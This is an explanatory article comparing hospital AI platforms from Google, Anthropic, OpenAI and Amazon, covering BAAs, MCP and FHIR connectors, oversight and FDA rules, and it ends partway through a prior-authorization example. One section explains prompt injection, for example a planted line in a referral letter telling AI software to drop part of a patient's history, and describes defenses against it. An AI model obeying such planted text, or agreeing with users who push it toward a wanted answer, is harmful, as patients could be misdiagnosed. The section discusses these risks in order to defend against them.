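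The legal position differs too. HIPAA binds providers, payers and their contractors, and it generally does not protect the copy of a record that a patient chooses to give a consumer app. ERP Today's *OpenAI Is Targeting Hospitals and Patients Alike with Healthcare Platform* raised this as a privacy question about OpenAI's strategy. The two products may look much the same on screen, but OpenAI's BAAs exclude its consumer plans, so a doctor who pastes a chart into a personal ChatGPT account moves patient data outside the hospital's agreement.

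OpenAI also has a product for individual professionals, ChatGPT for Clinicians. Its users can get a BAA and search the public medical sources, but they cannot connect to Epic. Anthropic and Amazon also serve patients directly. Claude Pro and Max subscribers in the US can link their own health records, and Amazon's health services business offers an assistant called Health AI. None of these is the kind of hospital product Google is competing with.

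### What the HIPAA labels promise

The US government does not certify software as HIPAA-compliant, so each company has settled on its own wording.

AWS labels more than 170 services "HIPAA-eligible", meaning that a customer may use them with patient data once it has a BAA with AWS. The short launch notice applied the label to every feature of Amazon Connect Health, while the longer post said only that the product was "built on HIPAA-eligible AWS infrastructure". The second statement is weaker because an application can mishandle data even when it runs on eligible infrastructure. A hospital should rely on the list of services in its agreement.

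Anthropic uses "HIPAA-ready" for a version of Claude that an Enterprise customer has to switch on. Anthropic warns that the standard Enterprise plan includes no BAA coverage until the Primary Owner, the administrator in charge of the account, accepts the agreement. The customer cannot later reverse the change in its settings. Even after the switch, the BAA does not cover some features that staff can still see, so they could put patient data into them by mistake.

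OpenAI says its workspace "supports" HIPAA compliance. In practice, OpenAI turns off unsuitable features by default and offers a BAA for the others. The March guide for API and ordinary business customers warns that following its advice does not ensure compliance.

For a buyer, all three labels mean roughly that the vendor will accept contractual duties for patient data in certain functions, if the customer sets those functions up correctly. None of the companies promises that a hospital's particular use will be lawful.

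The list of functions covered by the BAA can limit how much an agent does. OpenAI excludes tasks that start automatically when something happens in a connected app. If a hospital wants an agent to begin an appeal whenever a denial arrives in its billing system, the BAA doesn't cover that setup when the alert or the appeal contains patient data, although a staff member could still ask the agent to start. OpenAI also excludes web browsing by ChatGPT Work in the cloud, which would otherwise be one way to use an insurer's website that has no connector.

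### What a BAA leaves to the hospital

OpenAI's November 2024 healthcare addendum, an earlier version of its agreement, shows how a BAA can divide responsibility. OpenAI agreed to use patient data only as the contract and the law allowed, to protect it, to report breaches promptly, and to hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions. After the agreement ended, a customer could require OpenAI to certify that it had returned or destroyed the data.

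The customer took on most of the risk that the software would be wrong. It had to test accuracy in its own uses, restrict healthcare work to people with the necessary training and licences, and obtain any consents from patients. It also had to match each answer to the right person. If a matching error put another patient's allergies in the summary for the man with abdominal pain, the hospital was responsible under the addendum. OpenAI disclaimed responsibility for diagnoses, treatment and billing.

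The addendum also capped OpenAI's total liability at $1 million or three times what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. The cap would be $1 million for a hospital that paid $200,000 a year and $6 million for one that paid $2 million. A breach involving hundreds of thousands of patients could cost a hospital far more than either amount. A large health system may be able to negotiate better terms, but Anthropic does not allow changes to the standard BAA that customers accept online.

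Customers also handle daily security. Under OpenAI's March guide, customers of the API and the ordinary business edition must manage who can sign in, secure staff laptops and phones, monitor their use, and keep their own backups. They may not store the official patient record in the service. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* likewise makes each organisation responsible for ensuring that its own use is legal.

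Connecting other companies' tools means more contracts to check. For example, OpenAI's business associate agreement (BAA) for Codex does not cover outside services that Codex reaches on a customer's instructions. If an agent sends a patient's details to a separate scheduling company, the hospital needs to check its agreement with that company too. Openness to outside tools is what makes a product a platform, but each new connection can take patient data beyond what the original vendor has promised to protect.

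The chain can also run the other way, with a startup selling software built on a large company's model. OpenAI lets developers with an established history of using its API accept a BAA online without an enterprise contract. A hospital that buys such a developer's software signs a BAA with the developer, which has its own with OpenAI. Under the 2024 addendum, the developer had to tell the hospital about the limits of the model's output and require that only qualified people use it.

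## Connecting to third-party tools

Google is promoting Gemini for healthcare partly on its ability to integrate with third-party tools. Hughes reported that the company expects those integrations to reduce clinician burnout and make it easier for systems to exchange data. Integration can mean anything from looking up a billing code in a public database, which anyone with a web browser can do, to opening a patient's chart, which requires the hospital's permission and usually some technical work with its EHR vendor.

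### Four kinds of integration

The simplest connection is a lookup in a public reference database, which holds no patient data. Most of the connectors that Anthropic announced for hospitals and payers in January do this. They include Medicare's Coverage Database, which contains national and local coverage rules, and PubMed, which holds more than 35 million items of biomedical literature. These links save time and carry little risk, but rivals can easily match them because the data is public. The databases also have gaps. If the man with abdominal pain has insurance through his employer, Medicare's database won't contain his plan's rules for CT scans.

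Reading a patient's record is harder because the software needs access to the hospital's EHR, a way to tell which patient the question is about, and limits on what the person asking may see.

Calling another company's service means sending it a few facts and getting a result back. GoodRx, one of Google's launch partners, supplies local drug prices this way.

Some connections go further and hand work to another company's agent, which works out its own steps. The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) offers its guideline assistant to Google's customers in this way. Anthropic's January announcement included a research connector to Owkin, whose agent analyses images of tissue to detect cells and map tumours. A tumour map is a judgement and is harder to check than a drug price, so a hospital that relies on one has to evaluate the outside agent as well as its own.

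### What each product connects to

The table shows the main connections as of December 2026.

| Product | Public reference data | Patient records | Other companies' services | Other companies' agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini for healthcare | Clinical guidelines, Medicare datasets, clinical trial studies | Epic and Oracle Health, with NextGen planned | GoodRx drug prices, general business software | ASCO's guideline assistant, agents in Google's gallery |
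| Claude for Healthcare | Medicare coverage rules, ICD-10 codes, provider registry, PubMed, clinical trials registry | Uploads, or a link that the customer sets up | Medidata and other research services | Owkin's tissue analysis agent |
| OpenAI for Healthcare | Medical literature and guidelines, plugin for nine public sources | Epic, with UCSF as a pilot partner | Microsoft SharePoint, plugins that use MCP | Hospital staff build their own instead |
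| Amazon Connect Health | Billing codes, within its coding function | Epic, with Redox as another route to EHRs | Hospital phone systems | Software companies embed Amazon's functions instead |

Google has the broadest list of connections, although its healthcare product is still in preview. Some of them come from Gemini Enterprise, the workplace product it is built on. Google Cloud offers a clinical trials connector for Gemini Enterprise that can search for and retrieve studies. Gemini Enterprise also has an Agent Gallery, where customers can find and buy agents from other companies. Synthpop was the first healthcare company in the gallery, according to BriefGlance's *Google Taps Synthpop for First Healthcare AI Agent in Gemini Gallery*, which largely adopts Google's view of the gallery's benefits.

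OpenAI's list of connectors has changed the most, because its workspace launched with little more than medical search and SharePoint. Anthropic's main changes since January concern which of Claude's tools its BAA covers, so its hospital connectors are still strongest on reference data. Its list of research connectors is longer and includes Medidata, which supplies data on past enrolment in clinical trials. This data is more useful to a drug company or a research hospital than to a billing office.

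Amazon connects to fewer kinds of system, but integrates more closely with the ones it needs. A hospital can install the Epic link from Showroom, Epic's app store. Pennic's report on the November expansion also named Redox, a company that links health software to many different EHRs. AWS lets hospitals run phone calls on Amazon's own call-centre software, forward them to Amazon, or transfer them using SIP (Session Initiation Protocol), a standard for internet telephone calls. When a caller needs a person, the software transfers the call to staff with a record of what the caller has already said.

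For a clinic, one working link to its EHR may matter more than connectors to ten public databases, so counting connectors is a poor way to rank these products. A clinic that uses neither Epic nor Oracle Health would get less from Google's product today than the table suggests.

### A drug price through MCP

GoodRx's link to Gemini for healthcare uses MCP, the open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. *GoodRx Launches MCP Integration with Google Cloud Gemini for Healthcare* (Pennic, 2026) describes what a price request contains and returns. For example, the specialist might want to prescribe omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid, but the man is worried about the cost.

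1. GoodRx runs an MCP server, a program that makes its price search available to AI software. When the agent connects, the server returns a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language, and the values that the tool needs.
2. The specialist asks what a month's supply would cost near the patient's home. The platform gives the model this question together with the list of tools.
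3. The model selects the price tool and fills in the values: omeprazole, 20 mg, 30 capsules, and the patient's ZIP code (the US postcode).
4. The agent software sends the request to GoodRx's server. The server compares prices at local pharmacies and returns them with any coupons or discount cards.
5. The model writes an answer. It might give a price of $22 at one pharmacy and $11 at another with a coupon, which the man can show at the counter.

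The model requests GoodRx's prices when someone asks for them rather than storing them, although Pennic wrote that the integration connects the prices "directly into" Google's foundation models. Requesting them each time is an advantage because drug prices change. Pennic contrasted the integration with two older methods. Programmers either wrote a custom link between GoodRx and each AI product, which broke easily, or gave the software a stored copy of the data, which soon went out of date.

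A common standard such as MCP saves more work as the number of products grows. If four AI companies each connected to 30 outside services, building custom links would take 120 projects. With MCP, each company and each service builds its own side once, for a total of 34 projects. The real saving is smaller, because a hospital still has to arrange sign-in, contracts and testing for each service it uses.

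MCP also doesn't ensure that the values in a request are right. If the model takes an old dose from the chart, GoodRx will return an accurate price for the wrong prescription. The prices are also retail, so a patient whose insurance covers the drug may pay a different amount. Staff would have to check the patient's plan benefits to find that amount.

The request doesn't need the man's name, which limits what GoodRx learns about him. But it combines a drug with a ZIP code, and HIPAA generally treats a full ZIP code as identifying when it is attached to health data. A hospital's privacy office would therefore want to review even this small exchange before staff use it with real patients.

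### A record lookup through FHIR

MCP standardises how an AI model calls a tool, but it does not define a format for medical records. A connector can use FHIR for that.

To check the man's allergies, for instance, a connector would send his patient number to the clinic's FHIR server and request every "AllergyIntolerance" entry. The server would return a list with separate fields for the substance, the reaction and the date. The clinic's list for him is empty. The other hospital's list would be empty too, because the nurse who saw his hives recorded them only in a note. A correct request for allergy entries would therefore miss the hives. To find them, the connector would also have to request the notes, which FHIR labels "DocumentReference", and the model would have to read them.

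The two standards can work together in one lookup. CData, which sells software for connecting databases, publishes a guide to linking a FHIR server to Gemini Enterprise. An administrator enters the address of the server, which may be in Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud or on the hospital's own machines. Gemini Enterprise then sends its request to CData through MCP, and CData gets the data through FHIR. A hospital could use this approach for a system that Google's own connectors don't support, but another supplier would then have access to patient data. Epic's developer documentation now includes a guide to MCP alongside its FHIR material, and a guide to connectors for Agent Factory, its product for building agents.

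Amazon's telephone software needs more from Epic than FHIR provides. In its setup guide, AWS tells hospitals to enable FHIR R4, the current common version of the standard, and eight of Epic's private interfaces. These let the software find open appointment slots, look up insurance coverage, and book or cancel visits. The private interfaces work only with Epic, so a hospital that switched to Oracle Health would need a different link for the same tasks, even though both vendors support FHIR.

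### Whose permissions the agent uses

For Google's connectors to apply each user's existing permissions, the source system has to know who is asking.

CData's guide shows one way to do this with OAuth, a sign-in standard. The first time a doctor uses the connection, Gemini Enterprise opens a sign-in page. After the doctor signs in, the page returns a one-time code, which the software exchanges for a temporary digital pass called a token. The software attaches the token to each later request so the receiving system can identify the doctor and apply the right limits. Gemini never handles the doctor's password, and an extra check prevents anyone who intercepts the code from using it.

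Access rules are harder to maintain when another product connects the agent to the record. With CData, an administrator sets each user's permissions in CData's software. If an employee moves to a different department, the hospital may have to update those permissions as well as the ones in the EHR.

Copies of data create a similar problem. Pennic wrote that Google's customers don't have to migrate their data, but Google Cloud's *introduction to connectors and data stores* explains that some Gemini Enterprise connectors copy it on a schedule. The original stays in place, and the agent searches the copy. If an administrator pauses the copying, the agent may work from old information. Administrators are supposed to set up access control before sending data from sources such as Google Drive, because the rules have to accompany the copy. A hospital should ask which connectors query the record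 live and which rely on a copy, especially for allergies and medicines, where a day's delay could matter.

Even when an agent correctly inherits a user's permissions, those permissions may be too broad. Many hospitals let doctors open almost any chart, because they might need it in an emergency, and check the access logs for misuse afterwards. An agent with the same access could search thousands of charts in an afternoon, far more than a curious employee could open. The logs therefore need to show which requests came from the agent and who asked for them.

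Amazon can't use inheritance for telephone calls, because patients don't have staff accounts in the EHR. AWS's setup checklist instead requires a backend user, an Epic account that belongs to the software, with access to "all resources", which probably means all those that the integration uses. Either way, the account can reach many patients' data, so Amazon's software has to restrict each caller to the right record. The identity check at the start of the call takes the place of an employee's login. If it matches a caller to the wrong patient, Epic's permissions will not stop the software from reading out that patient's appointments.

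### What a customer can take to a rival

Pennic was partly right to present Google's support for outside agents and consulting firms as a way to prevent vendor lock-in, where a customer stays with a supplier because leaving would cost too much.

Connections built on MCP are the easiest part to move to another platform. GoodRx designed its server for use on several platforms, and its link to Google is the first deployment with a large business customer. If a hospital left Google for OpenAI or Anthropic, GoodRx could offer it the same price search there. The hospital could also keep using any MCP server it had built itself, such as one that reports how many beds are free. It would have to set up sign-in again and test the connection with the new model, but would not have to rewrite the server.

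Google Cloud also now runs more than 50 MCP servers that connect its services to Claude and ChatGPT as well as to Google's own tools. A hospital that stores research data in Google's cloud could query it from ChatGPT. This makes it easier to change agents, but the hospital would still pay Google to store the data.

The work a hospital puts into the platform is harder to move. Staff could copy a skill into another product, for example, since skills consist largely of written instructions. But a skill may refer to a particular connector by name, depend on how Google's platform divides up a task, or work well only with the model on which the hospital tested it. A surgical department that moved its pre-operation checks would need to test them again on real cases before trusting them.

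The hospital would also have to recreate its rules about who can use which functions and which model handles which task. It may need its logs to answer a complaint or a lawsuit long after the contract with Google has ended. The context that the agent has stored about the organisation may be of little use to a different product, even if the hospital can export it.

Consulting firms can increase lock-in as well as reduce it. If a hospital leaves Google's platform, it has to rebuild every custom workflow that Accenture or Deloitte built there. Kurian argued for the product by saying that healthcare needs a single orchestration layer across all its systems. The more work a hospital coordinates through that layer, the more disruptive removing it becomes, even if the connections below it are open.

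If Anthropic's models improve faster than Google's, a Gemini customer can switch to them without leaving Google's platform. Claude customers can choose among cloud providers, since Anthropic sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Neither option transfers a hospital's skills, rules and logs from one agent platform to another.

How hard it is to leave Amazon's product depends on the customer. A hospital that forwards calls from its existing phone system can stop forwarding them and have staff answer the phones again. It would lose the scheduling rules it had set up in Amazon's software, but keep its phone numbers and equipment. An EHR vendor that has built Amazon's note-taking into its own product would have to find a replacement and rewrite part of its software, and its hospital customers would have little say in the decision.

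A buyer can limit these costs by keeping its own copy of every skill and negotiating the right to export its logs in a usable format. It can also choose an MCP server over a connector that works with only one vendor's agent, when both are available.

### When retrieved text misleads the agent

Each new connector also brings in text that the hospital didn't write. A language model receives the user's question, the skill's instructions and the retrieved documents together, and can't always distinguish instructions from information. If a document contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone plants such a sentence deliberately.

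Hospitals take in a lot of outside text, including referral letters, patients' messages, and records from other providers. Someone could put a line in a referral letter telling AI software to leave out part of the patient's history. Instructions in a tool's description can also mislead the model, because it reads the description when deciding which tool to call.

Inherited permissions stop the agent from opening a chart that the doctor couldn't open, but a misled agent still has the doctor's legitimate access. The danger is greatest when the same agent can read confidential records and send information outside. GoodRx's price request is fairly safe in this respect because it has only a few narrow fields, while a tool that accepts a long free-text message could carry much more of the chart.

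Even if the agent can only read the record and a person makes any changes, a doctor who trusts a misleading summary may make the wrong decision. A summary can be misleading even when nobody intends harm. Doctors often copy old notes into new ones, so a diagnosis that a specialist ruled out two years ago may still appear in a dozen later entries, and a model could treat the repetition as confirmation.

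Google describes several layers of protection. BriefGlance named two products, Agent Gateway and Model Armor, that screen traffic between agents and other systems. Google Cloud also has a registry where administrators can manage approved agents and MCP servers, and access rules that deny particular actions. These denial rules are more dependable than filters against a misled agent because they block an action whatever led the agent to attempt it, while a filter has to detect a harmful instruction that could be worded in many ways. Constantin reported that the healthcare agent also works within set guardrails and under human oversight.

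These protections do not always apply automatically. For example, Google's VPC Service Controls put a boundary around a customer's cloud services to keep data from leaving. To put an existing clinical trials connector inside that boundary, an administrator has to delete the connector's data store and create a new one. This matters little for public trial listings, which are not sensitive, but it shows why a hospital should choose its security settings before it connects anything.

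Anthropic emphasises human review, as in its prior authorization example, and control over access. Individuals must opt in to link their own health records and can disconnect them at any time. Help Net Security's *Claude connects to more healthcare data under security oversight* raised the question of what happens to a summary of those records after Claude writes it. Hospitals face the same question, since the chart's access controls no longer protect a summary that a doctor pastes into an email.

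OpenAI has relied more on restricting what its agents can access, particularly on the web. These limits make the product less useful, but they reduce how much unknown text an agent reads while handling a patient's information. The plugins that the BAA now covers increase that exposure again, so a hospital would want to approve each one separately.

The outside text that Amazon's software receives comes mostly from callers, who can say anything. AWS limits the possible damage by restricting each function to a narrow task. The software that answers questions about parking draws on the hospital's own knowledge base and can't change anything for the patient. Requests for controlled substances always go to a pharmacist, and clinical questions go to a person. A caller might still manipulate the software into making a mistake, but the mistake would be confined to the few tasks the hospital has switched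 on.

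## How much of a task the software completes

Two products can have the same link to a hospital's records and do very different amounts of work with it. One shows a doctor what the chart contains. The other books a visit that no employee looks at. Five levels of automation cover the range:

1. **Find information.** The software retrieves facts and presents or summarises them.
2. **Draft.** It writes a note, letter or calculation for a person to edit and use.
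3. **Recommend.** It proposes a decision, which a person then makes.
4. **Act after approval.** It carries out a step in another system once a person agrees.
5. **Act alone within rules.** It completes the step itself, inside limits that the organisation set beforehand.

Software could handle an appeal against a denied claim at any of these levels. It might find the insurer's policy, write the appeal letter, advise the clerk whether to appeal, or send the letter when the clerk clicks a button. A hospital could also let it send every appeal worth less than $500 without a person's approval.

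| Level | Gemini for healthcare | Claude for Healthcare | OpenAI for Healthcare | Amazon Connect Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find information | Chart summaries, guideline search | Coverage rules, billing codes, medical literature | Clinical search, Deep Research | Patient history summaries, answers about parking and hours |
| Draft | Authorization requests, appeals, cost estimates | Documents, and code for health software | Letters, discharge summaries, reports | Clinical notes, after-visit summaries |
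| Recommend | Findings on medical necessity | Proposed authorization decisions | Depends on the agents that staff build | Billing codes with confidence scores |
| Act after approval | Not in patient charts | Depends on the customer's setup | Depends on the customer's setup | Prescription renewals, which need a prescriber |
| Act alone within rules | No standard function | No standard function | No standard function | Identity checks, bookings, refill requests, password links |

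The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI are the least certain because hospitals can build their own agents on both products. One hospital's agent may file a form, while another's may only draft it.

A low level does not always mean that someone checks the result. When Amazon's software answers a question about parking, it only finds information, but the caller hears the answer before any employee does. The lack of a check is harmless for parking, but it would be riskier if a hospital added instructions on what to eat before a scan.

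### Reading a chart without changing it

With Gemini for healthcare, a clinician has to complete any work that belongs in the patient's chart, although Kurian described in the launch post an orchestration layer that takes work "through to completion with human oversight". For instance, after the agent flags the two conflicts in the man's records, the specialist still has to correct the allergy and medication lists and order the scan.

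The read-only limit prevents the agent from storing its own mistakes in the record. Pharmacists, radiology staff, billing coders and the next emergency doctor may all read a chart, and most of them will assume that its entries are correct. If an agent updated 5,000 charts a day and made an error in 1% of them, it would add 50 errors a day until someone noticed the pattern.

But a wrong summary can still affect a decision. If the specialist orders contrast dye because the summary left out the allergy, the hospital's records show a human decision, even though the mistake came from the software.

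The doctor can also put the mistake in the chart by pasting the summary into a note and signing it. A later reader would have more trouble tracing that error than one in an entry the system had labelled as automatic.

The limit applies to patient records. For each other system the agent connects to, a hospital needs to find out whether the agent can only read data or can also change it, send messages or submit forms.

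Google may also lift the restriction, since Gioino said it applied only "for now". In March, at the health technology conference HIMSS, Google Cloud invited hospitals to imagine agents "autonomously handling claims and scheduling". None of the five skills in the November preview does either job on its own.

### One telephone call to Amazon's software

Suppose the specialist's clinic also uses Amazon Connect Health, and the man calls at 9 p.m., three weeks after his visit. He wants a follow-up appointment and more omeprazole, and he wonders whether he can take ibuprofen again.

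The software first confirms the patient's identity, using whichever details the clinic requires. Asking for only a few, such as name and date of birth, is quick for patients but makes it easier for a relative or a stranger to impersonate them.

He then asks for the appointment. AWS says on its product page that the software can handle complex specialty visits by following the health system's own triage rules, which determine who needs to be seen, by whom and how soon. For example, a clinic might reserve longer appointments for new patients or require a test result before a follow-up. The software checks the open slots and his insurance, then either books the visit or passes his preferences to staff for the next morning, depending on what the clinic has chosen. The trade site CX Today noted that no employee has to pick up the phone for a booking.

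If his omeprazole prescription has refills left, the software can take the request and ask whether he wants to collect the medicine or have it delivered. If none are left, a prescriber has to authorise a renewal. The software may also remind him, unprompted, that another medicine is about to run out.

His ibuprofen question ends the automated part of the call because AWS sends medication consultations and requests for controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers, to a pharmacist. Time-sensitive calls and other clinical questions also go to a person.

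Some of these escalation rules are easier to follow than others. Software can check a drug's name against a list of controlled substances and get the same answer every time. Recognising a clinical question takes judgement, because patients don't always phrase one as a question. If the man asks for an early appointment because his stomach "has been playing up" and mentions in passing that his stools are black, he may be bleeding internally. Software that treats this as only a scheduling request would offer him an appointment days later.

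AWS promises patients help at any hour and escalation to a person when they need one, but the hospital has to provide that person. A clinic with no nurse on call at 9 p.m. would need another plan, such as transferring urgent callers to a regional advice line.

AWS says it designed the telephone functions to address up to 60% of patients' calls. Even if a hospital reached that target, staff would still need to handle at least 40% of calls, and those would tend to be the harder ones.

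### Why narrow tasks allow more independence

Amazon's software acts alone because its tasks are small and have few possible results. An appointment slot is either free or taken, and the scheduling system can reject a double booking even if the language model requests one. The model handles the conversation, while ordinary software and the clinic's rules limit the possible results. No such limits apply to a chart summary, which could include or omit almost anything.

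The patient can also catch the software's mistakes. If it offers March 12 and the man wanted March 20, he can correct it before the booking goes through, but he can't correct a summary that he never sees.

Most booking errors are easy to undo. The clinic can move the appointment once someone notices the mistake, although a patient with an undiagnosed cancer may lose weeks in the meantime. Misidentifying a caller is worse, because nobody can take back information the software has given to the wrong person.

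Letting the software complete bookings is also more practical. If an employee had to approve each one, a patient who called at night would wait until morning for confirmation, and the clinic would still need someone to do the work. A doctor who asks Google's agent for a summary is already at the computer and about to make a decision, so a human step adds less delay and work.

Google's product covers a wider range of work but leaves the final step to a person, while Amazon's finishes a few routine jobs on its own. For clinical material, Amazon also leaves the final step to people, with clinicians reviewing the software's draft notes and staff validating its codes.

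### What human oversight requires

Google, Amazon and Anthropic all say their products work under human oversight. The phrase could mean that a doctor reads every source before acting on a summary, or only glances at the summary.

To check the summary for the man with abdominal pain, the specialist would need to confirm that each cited passage supports its statement, that the passage concerns this patient and is still current, that the conclusion follows from the facts, and that nothing important is missing. Google's citations make the first two checks much faster and help a little with the third, but they hardly help with finding omissions.

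Even the easy checks take time. If a summary contains 30 findings and each takes 20 seconds to verify, the review takes ten minutes. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend more than three hours on these reviews and might be quicker reading the charts. Most doctors would instead check a few findings and trust the rest.

Better software makes checking summaries harder in one respect, because it is natural to stop opening the sources when errors are rare. If one summary in 200 contained a serious error, a doctor who read 20 a day would encounter one about every ten working days.

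The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses the term automation bias for people's tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions. FDA's 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the software didn't prompt them. If a summary wrongly reports no allergies, the specialist might make both errors by ordering the contrast dye and skipping the usual question about past reactions.

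FDA argues that urgency makes automation bias worse, because the user has less time to consider other information. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, objects that FDA supports this concern with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute, and that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work. The criticism of the citation is fair, because an old aviation article cannot show how often a doctor today would accept a wrong summary from a language model. But FDA's weak citation doesn't show that doctors are immune to the bias, and having to make urgent decisions all day is a reason to worry about it more.

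The time a tool saves doesn't measure how much of a task it completes either, because a doctor could save more time by not reviewing the tool's output. Deans (2026), in *Anthropic’s health lead puts paperwork ahead of autonomous care decisions*, cites a randomised trial of two note-drafting tools and points out that a tool can shorten the time spent on a note while leaving the clinician to review the text and correct its errors.

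A hospital can make the review more realistic by requiring doctors to open the source for what matters most (allergies, blood thinners and recent test results) and letting them skim the rest. It could also have the agent list the records it searched and those it couldn't reach, which would reveal at least some gaps. It could put known errors into practice cases to see how many its doctors catch.

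Amazon's coding function attaches a confidence score to each code, which helps staff concentrate on the doubtful ones. However, staff may check a wrong code that has a high score less carefully than they would have without the score.

### The companies' case for paperwork first

The companies reply that they have started with work where mistakes do less harm and people can catch them. Google leaves medical decisions to clinicians, and AWS routes clinical questions to staff.

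Anthropic's head of healthcare, Syed Mohiuddin, argued for this order at the HLTH USA conference in Las Vegas on November 16. Deans reported that Mohiuddin thinks AI can help with paperwork now, but needs better information, validation and safety testing before it acts independently for a patient. Asked when AI might deliver care directly, Mohiuddin said there were "several steps" between answering questions and taking autonomous action. Developers would have to check whether the system has enough reliable information, and how it responds when a user pushes it toward a particular answer. Mohiuddin expected the first autonomous tasks to be low-risk, and presented this as a personal view, separate from Anthropic's product plans.

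The second of those checks is easy to overlook. A patient who wants antibiotics may describe a cold in the way most likely to get them, and a model that tends to agree with its users could accept that description. A doctor can examine the patient's throat, but software on a phone line has only the patient's account and whatever is in the record.

Starting with low-risk work is sensible, and Amazon's telephone functions fit that pattern. But paperwork and care overlap, so classifying a task as administrative is a poor guide to the harm a mistake could do. A badly prepared prior authorization request can delay a scan. A chart summary saves a doctor some reading, but the doctor then treats the patient based on it.

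Mohiuddin also said that a health assistant should help patients understand their next step, including whether they need to see someone in person, which clinician to choose and what it might cost. Estimating the cost is administrative, but advising patients on whether to see a doctor is close to medical judgement, and the FDA treats recommendations to patients more strictly than those to professionals.

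### Where FDA draws the line

In 2016, Congress removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Software that falls outside the definition does not need FDA's permission to go on sale. FDA revised its interpretation of the law on January 6, 2026, and issued a corrected version on January 29. The guidance is not binding, but it shows how the agency intends to apply the law. To stay outside the definition under this exemption, a decision support function has to meet all four of these criteria:

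1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

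Much of what Google's agent does for clinicians resembles FDA's examples of software that can stay outside the definition. Those examples include patient summaries, drug allergy warnings, comparisons between a patient's details and clinical guidelines, and alerts about redundant test orders. An alert that the man already had a CT scan last winter would probably stay outside the definition too, provided the doctor could see where the information came from.

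The 2026 revision relaxed one restriction from the 2022 version, under which software generally had to offer a list of options even when only one made medical sense. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when a single recommendation is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria. FDA has not changed its reading of the law, according to another law firm's analysis, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). FDA also has not defined when a single recommendation is appropriate.

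FDA's paired examples show how a small change can turn an aid into a regulated device:

| FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | FDA regulates as a device | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a report and suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the scan itself to produce the findings | The software reads an image |
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours | The decision is urgent |
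| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury | The patient may need immediate treatment |
| Recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms and history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | The software reads a signal |

By this standard, Google's agent could summarise the written report of the man's CT scan, but an agent that interpreted the scan for his doctor would be a device. Urgency could also make software a device. FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. An alert that test results suggest sepsis is therefore a device, although a summary of the same results for a routine visit is not.

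The fourth criterion is the hardest to apply to a language model. FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how they validated it, and that the output identify missing information. One of its examples is software, trained on 100,000 cases, that recommends follow-up after a mammogram. FDA still classes it as a device, partly because doctors cannot tell which facts from the record it used or which ones influenced the result. Google's citations would help show which facts the model used, but not why it gave one more weight than another.

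Covington found that FDA did not explain in the guidance how AI products could meet the criteria, although the agency had presented the revision as focused on AI. FDA also left unclear how it views the full range of documentation tools. It has previously indicated that clinical documentation software can count as administrative support, which would help explain why companies sell note-drafting tools without treating them as devices.

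Amazon's telephone functions probably count as administrative too, as long as they only arrange visits and pass on requests. Software that recommends treatment or diagnosis to a patient meets the definition of a medical device, though FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. Sending clinical questions to staff therefore helps AWS with regulation as well as safety. If the software told callers whether a symptom such as black stools could wait for a later appointment, it would be much harder to call it a scheduling tool.

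FDA is considering how to handle software that goes further. On August 18, FDA (2026) asked for public comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. The paper places each function on two scales, one for the software's activity and one for the harm a wrong output could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the activity scale as running from neutral information to information that urges a particular action, then action under a clinician's supervision, and then fully autonomous action.

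The second scale is needed because autonomy alone is a poor guide to danger. Advising someone whether to go to the emergency department for chest pain ranks as high risk, even though the software only provides information. Among unsupervised tasks, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks as less risky than starting stroke treatment. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products through FDA review, also reports that adding "talk to your doctor" to advice would not make the FDA consider it less directive.

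For agents, the paper proposes testing whether the software plans within safe limits, recognises when a tool has failed, and stops for a person before taking an irreversible action. These tests would suit an agent that writes to charts better than the current guidance does. But the paper does not settle which agents are devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and it is not a draft of new rules. RAPS's *GenAI* reported that FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, and Covington warned that a formal policy could be months or several years away.

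## Prior authorization as a test case

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all list prior authorization as a use for their products, so it is a good task for comparing them directly. Amazon Connect Health has no function for it.

Prior authorization takes a lot of time, at least by doctors' own account. Gioino cited American Medical Association figures that each physician completes about 40 requests a week, which take around 13 hours of physician and staff time, or roughly 20 minutes each. At 40% of practices, some employees do nothing else. The association represents doctors and lobbies for limits on prior authorization, so its numbers deserve some caution, but Highmark Health, which owns an insurer, describes the problem in similar terms. Its president, Karen Hanlon, told Gioino that when Highmark once asked its clinicians what it should fix after prior authorization, they told it to keep working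 on prior authorization.

Northwell's chief executive, D'Angelo, says its roughly 400 denial staff overturn more than 90% of refusals. If that's right, insurers turn down a lot of care that they later agree to pay for. D'Angelo was talking about denials in general, including those that arrive after treatment, so the figure doesn't show how many involve prior authorization. It is also weak evidence about denials elsewhere, since few hospitals can afford a department that size.

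### One request in seven steps

Suppose a 52-year-old woman has had back pain since February, and her doctor orders an MRI of her lower back. Her employer's health plan pays for the scan if she has first tried six weeks of treatment such as physical therapy, or if she has a sign of nerve damage such as new weakness in a leg.

1. The clinic's staff check whether her plan requires approval for this scan.
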